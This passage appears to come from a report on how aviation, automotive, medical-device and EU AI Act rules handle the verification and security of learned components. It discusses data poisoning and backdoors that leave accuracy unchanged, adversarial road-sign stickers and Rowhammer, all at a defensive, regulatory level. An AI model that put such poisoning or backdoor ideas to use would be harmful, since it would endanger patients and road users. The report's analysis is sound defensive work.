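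The study also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. PLCverif looks for inputs that make an assertion false, so most of the published assertions have the form "not (something bad)", but the one for the fan speed in ventilation mode lacks the "not". As written, it requires the fan speed to be outside its permitted range, and almost any normal reading would violate it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues confirmed a counterexample in a PLC simulator, so the fault in the network appears to be real and the missing "not" may be a printing error. An assessor would still have to compare the formula with the requirement, because PLCverif can't.

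### Road vehicles and medical devices

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for each AI component and its data, test the component against them, and document an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fink and colleagues report that it recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 5469, on AI and functional safety, neither of which is specific to cars. Because formal methods are only recommended, a manufacturer can explain why it used something else. That is easy to explain for a large camera network, since no verifier can handle one.

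Deliberate attacks on cars come under different rules. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to engineer a vehicle's cybersecurity, and UN Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system before a new vehicle type can be approved. A manufacturer may therefore have one team argue that the pedestrian detector is safe and another argue that an attacker cannot replace it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines both questions when it reviews a medical device. Since 2023, makers of internet-capable devices that contain software have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, along with a list of the device's software components. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a threat model and security tests. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers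 should consider. None of these documents requires a formal proof.

The FDA also allows changes to learned software under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of an insulin pump could retrain its controller on new patient data every six months and release the result if it meets the agreed accuracy targets.

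Such a plan is useful for patients, but it relies heavily on the test it specifies. If someone poisons the new data with a backdoor that leaves average accuracy unchanged, the retrained controller meets its targets and reaches patients without another FDA review. For a small controller, the manufacturer could also require every new version to pass the same formal verification as the first. Any retrained network that could exceed a dose limit within the verified range would then fail, whether the cause was poisoning or chance.

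### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

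This is the most explicit list of machine learning attacks in any of the rules considered here, but it doesn't require a tamper-proof system. The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how large an attack the system must withstand, and a provider can rely partly on detection and response. In the terms used here, the law requires tamper resistance and some tamper evidence. The reference to third parties covers an outsider who poisons a pretrained model that the provider then uses, but it fits poorly when the provider itself has planted a backdoor.

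A draft European standard is meant to make the duty more concrete. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it covers the attacks listed in the Act and will provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. If the European Commission officially recognises the standard, the Act lets authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies. If a test against a few known attacks is enough to meet the criteria, providers will have little legal reason to produce certificates or proofs.

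The high-risk duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reported that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

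Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that part of the Act. EASA's final specifications will therefore determine what an aircraft maker must do to resist poisoning.

### Between safety and security

Most of these rules divide the evidence between safety engineers and security engineers. Safety engineers ask what could fail and how often, considering parts that wear out at random and design mistakes, neither of which adapts to the defences. Security engineers start with an attacker with a goal and some means of access, and ask how to block or detect the attack. Their evidence is mostly about who can reach a system and how much effort a break-in would take.

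Tampering can invalidate safety calculations. For example, failure rates for redundant computers are often calculated on the assumption that faults are independent. A backdoor in a file that all the computers load breaks that assumption, and the calculation doesn't account for how often an attacker will use the backdoor.

Security evidence has the opposite gap. Aviation's security rules, known as Part-IS, require organisations to run an information security management system. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* gives the rules' starting dates as 16 October 2025 or 22 February 2026, depending on the organisation. Such a system can protect a weights file by controlling who may change it and recording changes, but it doesn't establish what the network does with an unusual input.

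Some attacks on learned models get past both security and safety checks. Poisoned documents can arrive through an ordinary data supplier without a break-in, and they make up such a small share of the data that a check of its quality and representativeness is unlikely to detect them. The security team may regard a sticker on a road sign as a perception problem, while the safety team may consider it too unlikely to test. Similarly, error-correcting memory that satisfies a safety engineer may not stop a Rowhammer attack.

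Researchers also separate safety from security. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, excluding work on cybersecurity because their subject was safe rather than secure machine learning. This distinction mostly disappears for a proof over a region of inputs. If a verifier shows that the valve stays shut for every reading in a range, the proof holds whether noise or an attacker produced the reading. Safety and security teams could both use that proof if they agree on a range that covers both the sensor's normal errors and the readings an attacker could cause.

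The security and safety teams can also disagree about when to replace a network. If someone discovers a backdoor in an approved network, the security team will want to replace the weights immediately, but the safety team can't approve the new weights until it has evidence for them. For ACAS Xu, that means rerunning the proofs. For a large vision network, the developer has to repeat the tests and rebuild the safety argument. Meanwhile, the operator has to keep using a network with a known backdoor, fall back on a simpler system, or take the vehicle out of service.
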